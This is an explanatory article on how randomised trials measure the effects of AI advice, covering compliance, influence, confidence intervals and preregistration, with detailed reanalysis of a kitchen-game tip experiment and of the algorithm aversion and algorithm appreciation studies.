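# Randomised trials of AI advice: measuring benefit, compliance and learning

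## What a randomised study of AI advice measures

In a randomised trial of AI advice, researchers randomly assign people to receive advice from an AI system or not, and compare what the two groups do and how things turn out for them. The advice might be a chatbot's answer about a sore back, a risk score on a judge's screen or a hint in a maths exercise. In each case, the person who receives the advice has to decide how to use it. They may ignore it, misread it, or do the same thing they would have done without it.

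Most tests of AI leave out the person receiving the advice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that current evaluation methods largely compare AI systems with each other. They interviewed 16 researchers who run trials with people. In AI policy, such trials are usually called "human uplift studies", which Paskov and colleagues call a misnomer because some of the trials find no uplift. People who ask AI for advice are worth studying because there are now so many of them. In *Directional AI Advice*, an account of a hospital trial in China, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's report that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

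### Why users and non-users make a bad comparison

Simply comparing people who use AI advice with people who don't is an unreliable way to find out whether it helps, because people choose whether to use it, and those who do are different to begin with. In the Chinese trial, Chen and colleagues offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% used it, and use was higher among patients who were younger, male, employed or on a first visit. If the users had received fewer prescriptions than the non-users, the chatbot might not have been the reason. Younger people with jobs are probably healthier, so they might have received fewer prescriptions anyway.

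Comparisons of pay have the same problem. The Danish survey in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) covered 18,000 workers in 11 occupations, with earnings data from official registers. Workers who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than the rest before it existed, so anyone who compared the two groups' wages today would wrongly attribute that earlier gap to ChatGPT.

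Researchers can adjust for recorded facts such as age, sex and past pay, but not for things nobody recorded, such as how worried a patient was or how puzzling the symptoms were. The resulting error can go in either direction. If people turn to a chatbot mainly when they are in trouble, for example, the advice will look harmful even if it helps them.

Random assignment avoids this problem. The researcher in effect tosses a coin for each person in the study to decide who is offered advice. Nothing about a person influences the coin, so on average the two groups contain the same mix of young and old, anxious and calm, and of traits that nobody measured. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the offer of advice caused the difference.

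Randomisation balances the groups only on average. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) warns against the common belief that it makes them equal in everything but the treatment. In any one trial, chance can put more of the sickest patients in one group. Large groups make a big imbalance less likely, but not impossible.

The researcher also has to keep people in the group where chance put them. In the hospital trial, that means counting every patient who received the offer, including the 83% who never used the chatbot. Leaving those patients out would again compare people who chose to use AI with people in general. The difference in outcome between everyone offered advice and everyone not offered it is the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*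 (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, makes it the primary analysis.

Randomisation doesn't prevent bias when people choose which tasks to enter or finish. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from August 2025 that randomly assigned whether 57 experienced software developers could use AI tools on each task. A growing number of developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Because these losses came before randomisation, the comparison was still fair for the remaining tasks, but it left out those where developers expected AI to help most. After randomisation, some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thought this problem was smaller, but it is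 a more serious kind of problem because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable.

### Four questions, and what to compare

People discussing whether AI advice "works" often conflate four questions: whether offering the advice improves the result, whether people act on it, whether acting on it helps them, and whether they do better later, when they no longer have it. The answers can easily differ. People may follow advice closely and gain nothing, and a pupil may get every algebra exercise right with a chatbot's help without learning any algebra.

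What a trial can measure depends partly on its arms, the groups to which participants are randomly assigned. In the AI-advice arm, participants get the advice or at least the chance to use it. In a no-advice control, they do the same task without any advice from the study. The difference in results between these two arms shows how much the AI adds to what people achieve on their own. An alternative-advice control gets advice from another source, such as a person, a simpler algorithm or a web search. Comparing it with the AI-advice arm shows how much better or worse the AI is than that source. A trial with both controls can also show whether advice of any kind helped. Some trials have several advice arms, as did the virtual kitchen experiment in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

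A trial measures the effect of AI advice relative to what the control group receives, which varies a lot between trials. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had given their control groups basic internet search in some studies, and human experts or other software in others. One of them mentioned Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. Two trials with different controls can report very different effects for the same AI system without either being wrong.

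A control arm can also remove effects unrelated to the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had control participants chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about hobbies, while the others discussed personal problems with the same model. Both groups had a friendly conversation with a machine, so any effect of the conversation itself on mood cancels out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the control group work on the same screen with the AI features switched off, because otherwise the benefits of a better layout may be attributed to the AI.

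Two weaknesses are hard to design away. The first is that the control group may secretly use AI. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug probably can't get it, whereas anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. If the AI helps, secret use makes it look less useful than it is, because both groups get some of the benefit. Researchers respond by monitoring the control group, lending out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards to people who admit using AI. The second weakness is that participants would notice if they were given a dummy chatbot, so some of the effect may come from what they expect of AI.

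### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial of 200 people with back pain, a researcher randomly assigns 100 to an advice arm, where a chatbot tells each of them to go for a walk every day, and all of them read the advice. The other 100 form a no-advice control. After a month, the researcher counts how many people walked daily and how many recovered.

| | Advice arm (100 people) | No-advice control (100 people) | Difference |
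|---|---|---|---|
| Walked daily | 70 | 50 | 20 points |
| Recovered | 64 | 60 | 4 points |

Compliance means acting as the advice says, whatever the reason, and here it is 70%. That sounds like a persuasive chatbot. But half of the control group went walking too, and no one had told them to. Influence is compliance among people who got the advice, minus the share who act that way without it, which makes 20 points. Most of the people who did as the chatbot said would have done so anyway. A study without a control arm would have only the 70% to report. (Where the answer is a number, such as an estimate of a price, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance.)

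The offer raised recoveries by 4 points, from 60 to 64. This is small next to the compliance rate, and it is a net effect. Perhaps 4 of the 20 extra walkers recovered because they walked, and the other 16 would have fared the same either way. Or perhaps walking cured 12 of them and made 8 worse. The table would be identical in both cases, but the difference would matter to a doctor. High compliance is good only if the advice is good for the person who gets it, so some trials measure appropriate reliance, which is whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

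Comparing people within the advice arm cannot show whether acting on the advice helps, because chance decided only who got the advice. Suppose 50 of the 70 walkers recovered (71%), against 14 of the 30 who stayed at home (47%). People with mild pain find it easier to walk and are more likely to recover whatever they do, so the gap of about 25 points may be partly or wholly due to how mild their pain was. A comparison of users with non-users has the same flaw.

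The table also doesn't show whether anyone learned. The next time their backs hurt, people in the advice arm may remember to walk, or they may open the chatbot again. To find out, the researcher would need an unaided test, taken when people no longer have access to the AI.

In the example, everyone in the advice arm read the advice, but outside the laboratory, take-up (the share of people offered an AI tool who use it) varies widely. It was 17% in the hospital. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that giving students a ChatGPT account and permission to use AI raised use by 65.9 percentage points, from close to zero in the control group. The effect of the offer depends on both how good the tool is and how many people use it, so a good tool that few people open can appear to have little effect. A hospital deciding whether to put a chatbot on its booking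 page still needs the effect of the offer, because it can't make patients use the chatbot. A patient deciding whether to open the chatbot needs the effect on users, which takes further assumptions to estimate.

### Confidence intervals and preregistration

The researcher might not get 4 points again if they repeated the trial with 200 other people. A confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is a range of effect sizes around the estimate that fit the data reasonably well. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals over and over in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. It does not follow that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence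 intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read such results and found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians.

In the back-pain trial, the standard formula gives an interval of about −9 to +17 points for the effect on recovery and about +7 to +33 points for influence. The researcher can be fairly confident that the advice got people walking, but cannot yet tell whether it helped them. This often happens with advice because only people whose behaviour it changes can gain from having followed it, so the effect on outcomes is smaller than the effect on behaviour. With 2,500 people in each arm and the same percentages, the interval for recovery would shrink to about +1 to +7 points.

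An interval that includes zero is not evidence of no effect. Greenland and colleagues list that reading among the common mistakes. In this example, the interval also includes a benefit of 15 points, which would be an excellent result for a chatbot. A careful report would roughly follow the template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and say that, among adults with back pain, assignment to the chatbot's advice changed recovery after one month by an estimated 4 points (95% interval −9 to +17), compared with no advice. Claims about other patients, other chatbots or longer periods would need their own evidence.

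The interval also reflects only chance, assuming that everything else went to plan. In METR's first trial, with the AI tools of February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the later trial, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The second interval doesn't account for the enthusiasts who stayed away, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimate.

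Preregistration guards against a different danger, that researchers will choose their outcomes and analysis after seeing the data. Before assigning anyone, they publish what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Suppose the back-pain researcher had also recorded sleep, mood, days off work and other outcomes, twenty in all. Even if the advice were useless, about one outcome would be expected to give an interval that excludes zero by chance, and a paper that reported only that outcome would make the advice look effective. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a widely used checklist for reporting trials, cites good evidence that such selective reporting happens in medicine, and evidence that registration deters it. Researchers may still change their plans if they report the change and explain why. Chen and colleagues preregistered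 the hospital trial. However, a registry entry often leaves the details of the analysis vague, so Hopewell and colleagues also ask authors to make the full protocol and statistical plan available.

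## A kitchen game with four kinds of advice

The kitchen experiment in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* has one control with no advice and two with alternative advice. Because the task is a computer game, the researchers could tell from players' moves whether they followed a tip, without asking them.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri wanted to help people in jobs where each decision affects the next, and where good rules are simple but hard to discover. Experienced doctors, for example, have learned to order laboratory tests early in a visit. A beginner may take a long time to notice that this shortens the visit, because so many other things also affect its length. The researchers began collecting data in the summer of 2020. *Management Science* accepted their paper in December 2024 and printed it in 2026. Their AI is far simpler than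 a chatbot. It has a neural network with only 50 hidden units, which learned to play the game well, and an algorithm that compares good play with human play and produces one line of advice.

### The game

The player manages a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who have to serve four burgers. For each burger, someone must chop the meat, then cook it, then plate it. At each time step, the player can give an available task to any idle worker or let that worker wait. The aim is to serve all four burgers in as few steps as possible. The workers take different numbers of steps over each task:

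| | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players don't see these numbers and find out how slow a worker is at a task only by assigning it. The main difficulty is deciding what to do with an idle worker when the only available task is one that worker is bad at. A server who starts cooking can't plate anything for the 12 steps it takes, but leaving the server idle gets nothing done.

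Nothing in the game is random, so the researchers could work out the best possible result, which is 20 steps with all three workers. To achieve this, the chef cooks three of the burgers and never plates, and the server never cooks, even though that means standing idle for a while. In the understaffed version, the chef has left and the best possible result is 34 steps. Some of what players have just learned is now wrong, because the server has to cook two of the four burgers, despite being the slowest cook, and neither worker should ever be idle.

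The researchers ran a separate experiment for each version. In the fully staffed experiment, people played three rounds with all three workers. In the understaffed experiment, they played two rounds with all three and then four rounds without the chef. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned a bonus for speed. In an understaffed round, the bonus was 75 cents for 34 steps, 35 cents for 35 or 36, 15 cents for 37 or 38, and nothing for more than 38.

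### How the algorithm chooses a tip

In a first phase, 183 people played the fully staffed version and 172 the understaffed one, all without tips. The algorithm then searched the records of their games for the one rule that would have saved the most steps.

In the researchers' notation (slightly simplified here), a policy specifies what the player does in every situation. The players' usual policy is h, and J(h) is the total reward it earns on average. Since the player loses one point per step, a higher J means a faster finish. A tip ρ has the form "in situations of this kind, take this action". A player who follows it has the policy h ⊕ ρ, which takes the tip's action wherever the tip applies and plays as usual everywhere else. The algorithm looks for the tip that makes J(h ⊕ ρ) as large as possible, which is the best single correction to the way people already play rather than the best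 description of perfect play.

No one has played with the tip yet, so there are no data on J(h ⊕ ρ), and running an experiment for every candidate tip would cost too much. The researchers instead put a value on each move. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward still possible after taking action a in situation s. Suppose a perfect move would allow the player to finish in 20 more steps, but the player's actual move allows 23 at best. That move has lost three steps. The gap between a player's result and a perfect result is the sum of these losses over the whole game.

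The algorithm can then score a tip using the old records. It goes through the recorded games and, wherever the tip applies, replaces the player's action with the tip's action. The score is

Score(ρ) = average over recorded games of Σ Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over the steps of the game, and a′ is the tip's action if the tip applies in situation s and the player's own action if it doesn't. The tip with the highest score wins.

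This shortcut assumes that people who follow the tip will meet roughly the same situations as the people in the records, who had never seen it. The researchers found no large shift in practice. But a player who assigns cooking to the server will have a differently organised kitchen ten steps later, and may manage it badly. The score can't capture those mistakes because the people in the records had no chance to make them.

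The raw rules are too specific to be useful (one might concern who cooks the second burger), so the algorithm merges them into tips such as "server should cook twice". It discards rules that apply in fewer than 10% of recorded situations and rules that contradict good play more than half the time. It gives only one tip because players in early pilots couldn't use combinations of tips. The researchers ran it on the games of the slowest quarter of players, whom they most wanted to help, but got the same tips from everyone's games.

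They also built a naive algorithm for comparison. It uses the same formula, but replaces Q with a count of how often perfect play includes that action in that situation. An action therefore scores well if it is common in perfect play, even if it saves little time.

### The four arms and their results

The fourth kind of advice was the tip that won a vote among the first-phase players. After their last round, these players saw a list of 13 or 14 tips, always including the algorithm's, and voted for the one they thought would help future players most. The winning tip got about 28% of the votes in each version. Counting only the votes of the top 5% of players would have produced the same winners.

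The researchers then recruited new players and randomly assigned them to one of four arms.

| Arm | Tip in the fully staffed game | Tip in the understaffed game |
|---|---|---|
| No-advice control | none | none |
| Algorithm's tip | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Players' tip | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Naive algorithm's tip | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

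The fully staffed experiment has results for 1,317 people and the understaffed one for 1,011. The preregistered main outcomes in both were the average number of steps in the final round and the share of people who reached perfect play.

In the fully staffed game, the algorithm's tip helped moderately. In the final round, 35% of the people who saw it played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other arms. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* gives averages of 22.99 steps with the algorithm's tip (22.5 in the main paper), 23.86 with no tip, 24.04 with the naive tip and 24.06 with the players' tip. People who saw the players' tip were therefore slightly slower than the control group in this version, which doesn't fit the main paper's statement that the players' tips consistently beat no tip. The players'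 tip was right but too vague to act on, because it didn't specify which workers should be idle or when.

The understaffed game was harder, and the differences between the arms were clearer. The table shows the average number of steps in each of the four rounds without the chef.

| Arm | 1st round | 2nd round | 3rd round | 4th round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-advice control | 38.73 | 38.21 | 38.17 | 37.82 |
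| Algorithm's tip | 38.19 | 37.77 | 37.25 | 37.14 |
| Players' tip | 38.26 | 37.85 | 37.62 | 37.62 |
| Naive algorithm's tip | 38.74 | 38.38 | 38.42 | 38.37 |

In the last round, 19% of people who saw the algorithm's tip reached 34 steps, compared with under 1% in every other arm. On average, though, the tip saved only 0.68 steps compared with no tip. That is less than 2% of the total time, or about 18% of the 3.82-step gap between the control group and perfect play. The algorithm had forecast a saving of 2.32 steps if everyone followed the tip.

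These two results are consistent if the tip mainly helped a minority. If 19% of the group finished in 34 steps and the whole group averaged 37.14, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, roughly the same as people who got no tip. So the tip probably helped about one player in five a lot and most of the rest little. The average effect could be the same if the tip had helped everyone slightly.

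In the first understaffed round, the players' tip did almost as well as the algorithm's, and anyone who stopped the trial there would have concluded that the two were equally good. The algorithm's tip pulled ahead only in the last two rounds. The main paper's claim that the control group needed four rounds to match the first-round performance of people with the algorithm's tip seems to overstate the tip's advantage. The control group almost matched that performance in its second round (38.21 against 38.19) and passed it in its third.

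The most surprising result is that the naive tip left people 0.55 steps slower than no tip did. The tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", is correct in that the sous-chef does plate twice in a perfect game. But plating comes at the end of each burger, and the bottleneck in this kitchen is cooking. Players who followed the tip without changing who did the cooking were adding one part of a good plan to a bad one. This complicates appropriate reliance, which treats following correct advice as a success. In a task with many linked decisions, whether advice is correct can depend on what the person does next.

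One weakness of the experiment is that many participants were left out of the analysis. Bastani and colleagues analysed 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started the understaffed experiment, and 1,317 of the 2,025 who started the fully staffed one. The rest dropped out or met one of the preregistered grounds for exclusion, such as failing an attention check or not finishing a round within 45 steps. The 45-step limit could bias the comparison, because a tip can change how well people play. If a confusing tip pushed weak players past the limit, its arm would lose its worst results and look better than it should. The researchers ran all the arms at the same time, which rules out differences in who was on Mechanical Turk that week, but doesn't rule out this bias. The arm with the algorithm's tip ended up with 247 people, close to a quarter of the total, so a large imbalance is unlikely, but confirming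 that would require the numbers who started in each arm.

### High compliance, little influence

The researchers measured compliance from the game records. Someone in the "server should cook twice" arm complied in any round where the server cooked exactly two burgers. This is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they took the advice, as some chatbot trials have to do. Using game records works less well for vague advice. For "strategically leave some workers idle", the researchers counted anyone as complying who ever left a worker idle while a task was available. They couldn't know whether the player had done it strategically, although the bonus for speed gave people little reason to do it otherwise.

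People followed the players' tip far more than the algorithm's. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri report that compliance in the understaffed game was 83% to 88% for the players' tip, "server should cook once", and 24% to 48% for the algorithm's, "server should cook twice". Distrust of machines can't explain the difference, because the researchers hadn't told players where the tips came from. In a pilot with 90 people, labelling the tip as coming from an AI algorithm made no meaningful difference to compliance, though a study that small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

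More likely, one tip fit better with what people already believed. Everyone had just played two rounds in which the server should never cook, so asking the server to cook one burger was a much smaller departure than asking for two. When the researchers asked people in the fully staffed experiment to imagine the kitchen without its chef, the most popular tip was that the server shouldn't cook at all. Some players found even "cook once" absurd. "It stunk honestly," one wrote. "The server takes forever to cook."

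The compliance figures have to be read against the control group. In the understaffed kitchen, people who had seen no tip had the server cook exactly once about as often as people who had seen the players' tip. The influence of the players' tip was therefore close to zero, despite compliance above 80%. The algorithm's tip had lower compliance but much more influence, because without the tip few people thought of making the server cook twice.

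The players' tip was also wrong, which limited how much it could help, because no one can finish in 34 steps if the server cooks only once. The first-phase players had seen that the server needed to cook more than before, but not how much more. Their tip still seems to have helped at the start, when people who saw it were about half a step faster than the control group. It may have saved them a round of learning that the server had to cook at all. By the last round the advantage had shrunk to 0.2 steps.

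Compliance with the algorithm's tip roughly doubled over the four rounds. Lee and Sinchaisri read the written comments of the 247 people who saw the tip alongside their results. Some treated it as a rule they had to obey, some as a general hint to use the server more, and some as an option to try out. One player asked whether chopping counted as cooking. Many ignored the tip at first. One of them kept the server to one burger for two rounds and took 38 steps each time, then tried the tip and finished in 34 steps twice in a row. Another player tried it immediately, took 41 steps, decided the tip was bad and went back to one burger, finishing in 38 steps in every remaining round.

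These records also show that following the tip was not enough to play well. Lee and Sinchaisri describe one player who had the server cook twice in three rounds and needed 40 or 41 steps in each. Another never had the server cook more than once and got down to 35 steps. In the final round, about 48% of players in the arm complied and 19% played perfectly. Perfect play requires the server to cook twice, so about two in five of those who complied also got everything else right.

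### Paying people to comply

In a preregistered follow-up, the researchers tested ways to get people to follow the algorithm's tip. They randomly assigned 1,496 people to five arms, all of which played the understaffed version and saw the tip. The first arm got only the tip, as before. The second was also paid to comply, earning the maximum bonus in each of the first two understaffed rounds if the server cooked twice, however long the round took. The third saw an added message saying that most of the best players had adopted the rule and reached 34 steps with it. The fourth got both the pay and the message. The fifth saw "server should cook once" in the first understaffed round and "server should cook twice" after that, so that they could get used to the idea gradually.

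Testing the payment made sense because trying the tip was risky. A player who experimented and took 41 steps lost the bonus for that round. The payment removed this risk for two rounds, then the ordinary bonus returned.

| Arm, compared with the tip alone | Change in final-round compliance | Steps saved in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +18% | 0.4 |
| Pay and message | +13% | 0.01 |
| Message | +8% | −0.2 (slower) |

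The compliance figures appear to be percentage points, judging by the accompanying test statistics. The gradual approach didn't meaningfully raise compliance by the end. The researchers suspect that the intermediate step confused people.

People who had earned money for making the server cook twice kept doing it after the money stopped. It is less clear that the message had a lasting effect, because the main paper describes all the interventions as ending after two rounds, but according to Bastani and colleagues the message stayed on the screen for all four.

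The researchers conclude that raising compliance may not improve performance, and stress that an 18% rise in compliance saved "a mere 0.4 steps". But 0.4 steps is an average over everyone in the arm, most of whom handled the server's cooking as they would have without the payment. If the whole gain went to the extra 18 people in every 100 who complied, they saved about 2.2 steps each, close to the 2.32 steps that the algorithm had forecast for people who follow the tip. On this reading, the payment worked about as well as anyone could have expected.

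The other two arms fit the researchers' conclusion better, since compliance rose in both and performance didn't improve. But all these estimates are imprecise. A two-sided 95% interval for the effect of pay, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about zero to 0.8 steps. The published p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), reported that neither the differences in performance among the five arms nor the effect of the message on compliance was statistically significant. If each extra complier gains about 2.2 steps, the arm with both pay and message should have improved by about 0.3 steps, which is too little to distinguish reliably from zero in a trial of this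 size.

The follow-up shows that paying people for two rounds can get them to adopt a rule they find implausible and keep following it, but it doesn't establish how much this helps them. The main experiment gives stronger evidence that compliance can fail to help, since people there followed the naive algorithm's correct tip and got slower.

### Did players learn more than the tip?

The most ambitious claim in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* is that the algorithm's tip helped people discover other parts of the perfect strategy for themselves. The evidence is cross-compliance, which means acting in line with advice one was never shown. The researchers checked every player's moves against all three tips and against a fourth rule, "server chops once", which is part of perfect play but which no one saw. Some players will match a rule by accident or work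 it out unaided, so only cross-compliance above the control group's level counts as evidence.

In the understaffed game, people in the control group and people who saw the players' tip tended to match only "server should cook once". People who saw the naive tip matched that tip and little else. People who saw the algorithm's tip also tended to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, although no one had suggested either. They were the only group that became less likely over the four rounds to have the server cook only once.

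The last of these findings adds nothing to the others, because a server who cooks exactly two burgers has not cooked exactly one. As compliance with "cook twice" rises in this arm, compliance with "cook once" almost has to fall, whatever people have understood.

The findings about plating and chopping are better evidence, but they may also partly follow from how long cooking takes. Cooking two burgers keeps the server busy for 24 steps, so the sous-chef, the only other person in the kitchen, has to do most of the chopping. A player could arrive at "server chops once" by giving each task to whoever was free. The researchers explain the plating result similarly: the tip frees the sous-chef to plate later. That is useful and a good reason to prefer a tip about a bottleneck, but it doesn't require the player to have grasped a strategy. The 19% who reached 34 steps are more convincing evidence,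 because some players who made the server cook twice still needed 40 steps or more, which shows that the rest of the plan doesn't follow automatically.

The fully staffed experiment offers less support. Bastani and colleagues found that people in every arm came to match all the tips, including those they hadn't seen, although the arm with the algorithm's tip did as well as the others or better. They also checked a rule that no one had seen, that the server shouldn't cook. People learned it by playing, with no significant difference between the arms in any round.

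Practice also explains much of the improvement in the understaffed game. Between the first and last rounds without the chef, people with the algorithm's tip got faster by 1.05 steps, and people with no tip by 0.91. The gap between the groups was 0.54 steps in the first of these rounds and 0.68 in the last. On average, then, the tip made people faster from the start but only slightly increased how much they improved afterwards. The groups differed more clearly in the share of people who played perfectly.

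Even the control group received some advice. In the first two rounds of the understaffed experiment, while the chef was still present, everyone saw the algorithm's tip for the full kitchen, "chef should never plate". The researchers did this so that participants in every arm would learn the basic game in the same way. The comparison between arms is still fair, because chance decided who got which tip afterwards. But it measures the effect of a second tip on people who have already had a good one and may trust the next one more because of it. The effect could differ for people new to such advice.

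The main problem with the learning claim is that players saw the tip before every round, including the last, so the final scores show how well people play with advice. The lasting effect of pay doesn't support the claim, because the researchers withdrew the money but kept the tip. To show that people had learned something they could keep, the experiment would have needed a final round in which no one saw a tip, and ideally another such round in a kitchen with different workers.

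Sinchaisri has since studied that question with Blaettchen in *Precise or Broad?*. They note that research on how people respond to algorithmic advice, including the kitchen study, largely measures performance while the advice is present. In two online experiments about charging an electric car on a long drive, they took the advice away. Exact numerical instructions helped most while people had them, but broader guidance could lead to better performance once the advice was gone and the driving conditions had changed. "Server should cook twice" is closer to an exact instruction, and it suits a kitchen with a particular sous-chef and server.

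## Estimates and donations: how far advice moves a decision

In the kitchen game, a player either let the server cook two burgers or didn't, so the researchers could count who complied. Many other decisions are amounts, such as what to offer for a house or how much to give to charity, and people can go part of the way toward an adviser's suggestion. Psychologists study such decisions with the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant, called the judge, gives a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one.

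### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar contains 200 sweets, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240. The guess has moved 40 of the 100 sweets separating it from the advice, so the weight is 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it fully has a weight of 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out that the formula treats the final answer as a weighted average of the first guess and the advice, which here is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240.

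If the adviser is a random person who knows about as much as the judge, averaging their two estimates is usually most accurate, because their errors partly cancel. This gives a rough standard of 0.5 for the weight people should put on advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu give a lower range, 20% to 30%.

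The first estimate serves as a control because it records what the judge thought before seeing any advice. In the kitchen experiment, researchers needed a separate control group to see that the players' tip had almost no influence. Using the first estimate as the control assumes that people wouldn't have changed their minds anyway when asked a second time. Researchers can check this by adding an arm in which people estimate twice without advice.

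### Problems with the measure

Dividing by the distance between the first estimate and the advice causes problems when that distance is zero or small. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the weight is undefined when the two are equal. Researchers then have to leave out people who agreed with the adviser from the start, and if the advice is good, these are the people who knew most. When the two are nearly equal, a small revision can produce an extreme weight. If the first guess is 299, the advice is 300 and the final guess is 295, the weight is −4.

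A negative weight means the judge moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the judge overshot it. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats negative weights as a sign of distrust, but they can also come from people who guess again at random. Logg and colleagues, following earlier studies, counted every value below 0 as 0 and every value above 1 as 1. This correction stops a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it can also make advice look more influential than it is. Suppose everyone ignores advice that is 100 away from their first guess and guesses again, with half moving 10 toward the advice and half moving 10 away. The average weight is 0, but after the correction it is 0.05. This affects comparisons between two arms less, because the correction tends to raise both averages.

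An average weight of 0.4 could also mean either that 100 people each moved 40% of the way to the advice, or that 40 adopted it and 60 ignored it. If the advice is badly wrong, everyone in the first group ends up somewhat wrong, while in the second group 40 people are badly wrong and the rest are unharmed. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the decision in two stages. Judges first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move.

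Asking for a first estimate can itself change the answer. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who made their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw it first tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of them ended up close to it. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this work, those who estimated first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, though both groups did better than people with no advice. Few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, so participants in a judge-advisor experiment may use advice more carefully than people usually do.

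The measure doesn't suit questions with a few fixed answers. For those, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, most of this research concerned statistical formulas, and its two best-known papers seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In their first study, 361 people at a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. The researchers randomly assigned them to see beforehand 15 of their own forecasts with the correct answers, 15 of the model's, both, or neither. Participants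 then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In the paid round, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 rather than $1.38. In a later online study, 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who bet on the model in each arm.

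| What people saw first | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People were less willing to rely on the model after seeing it make mistakes, but no less willing to rely on themselves after seeing their own. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better, and most of them still bet on the human. The same thing happened when the human forecasts came from another participant, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. The effect was much smaller in the airline study, about 15 percentage points compared with 40. Perhaps people have less reason to abandon a model that is usually close to the truth.

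In the top row of the table, people who hadn't seen any forecasts chose the model at least as often as they chose themselves. As Logg and colleagues point out, this doesn't support the claim that people dislike algorithms in general, though other researchers have often cited this paper as evidence for it.

Logg and colleagues used weight of advice, and randomised only the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one, a difference of 0.15 (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25, calculated from the published test statistic).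 The advice was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. Individual weights in the algorithm arm had a standard deviation of 0.37, which is more than if they had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many people must have nearly ignored the advice or nearly adopted it.

The label had a similar effect when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result and offered a prize for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

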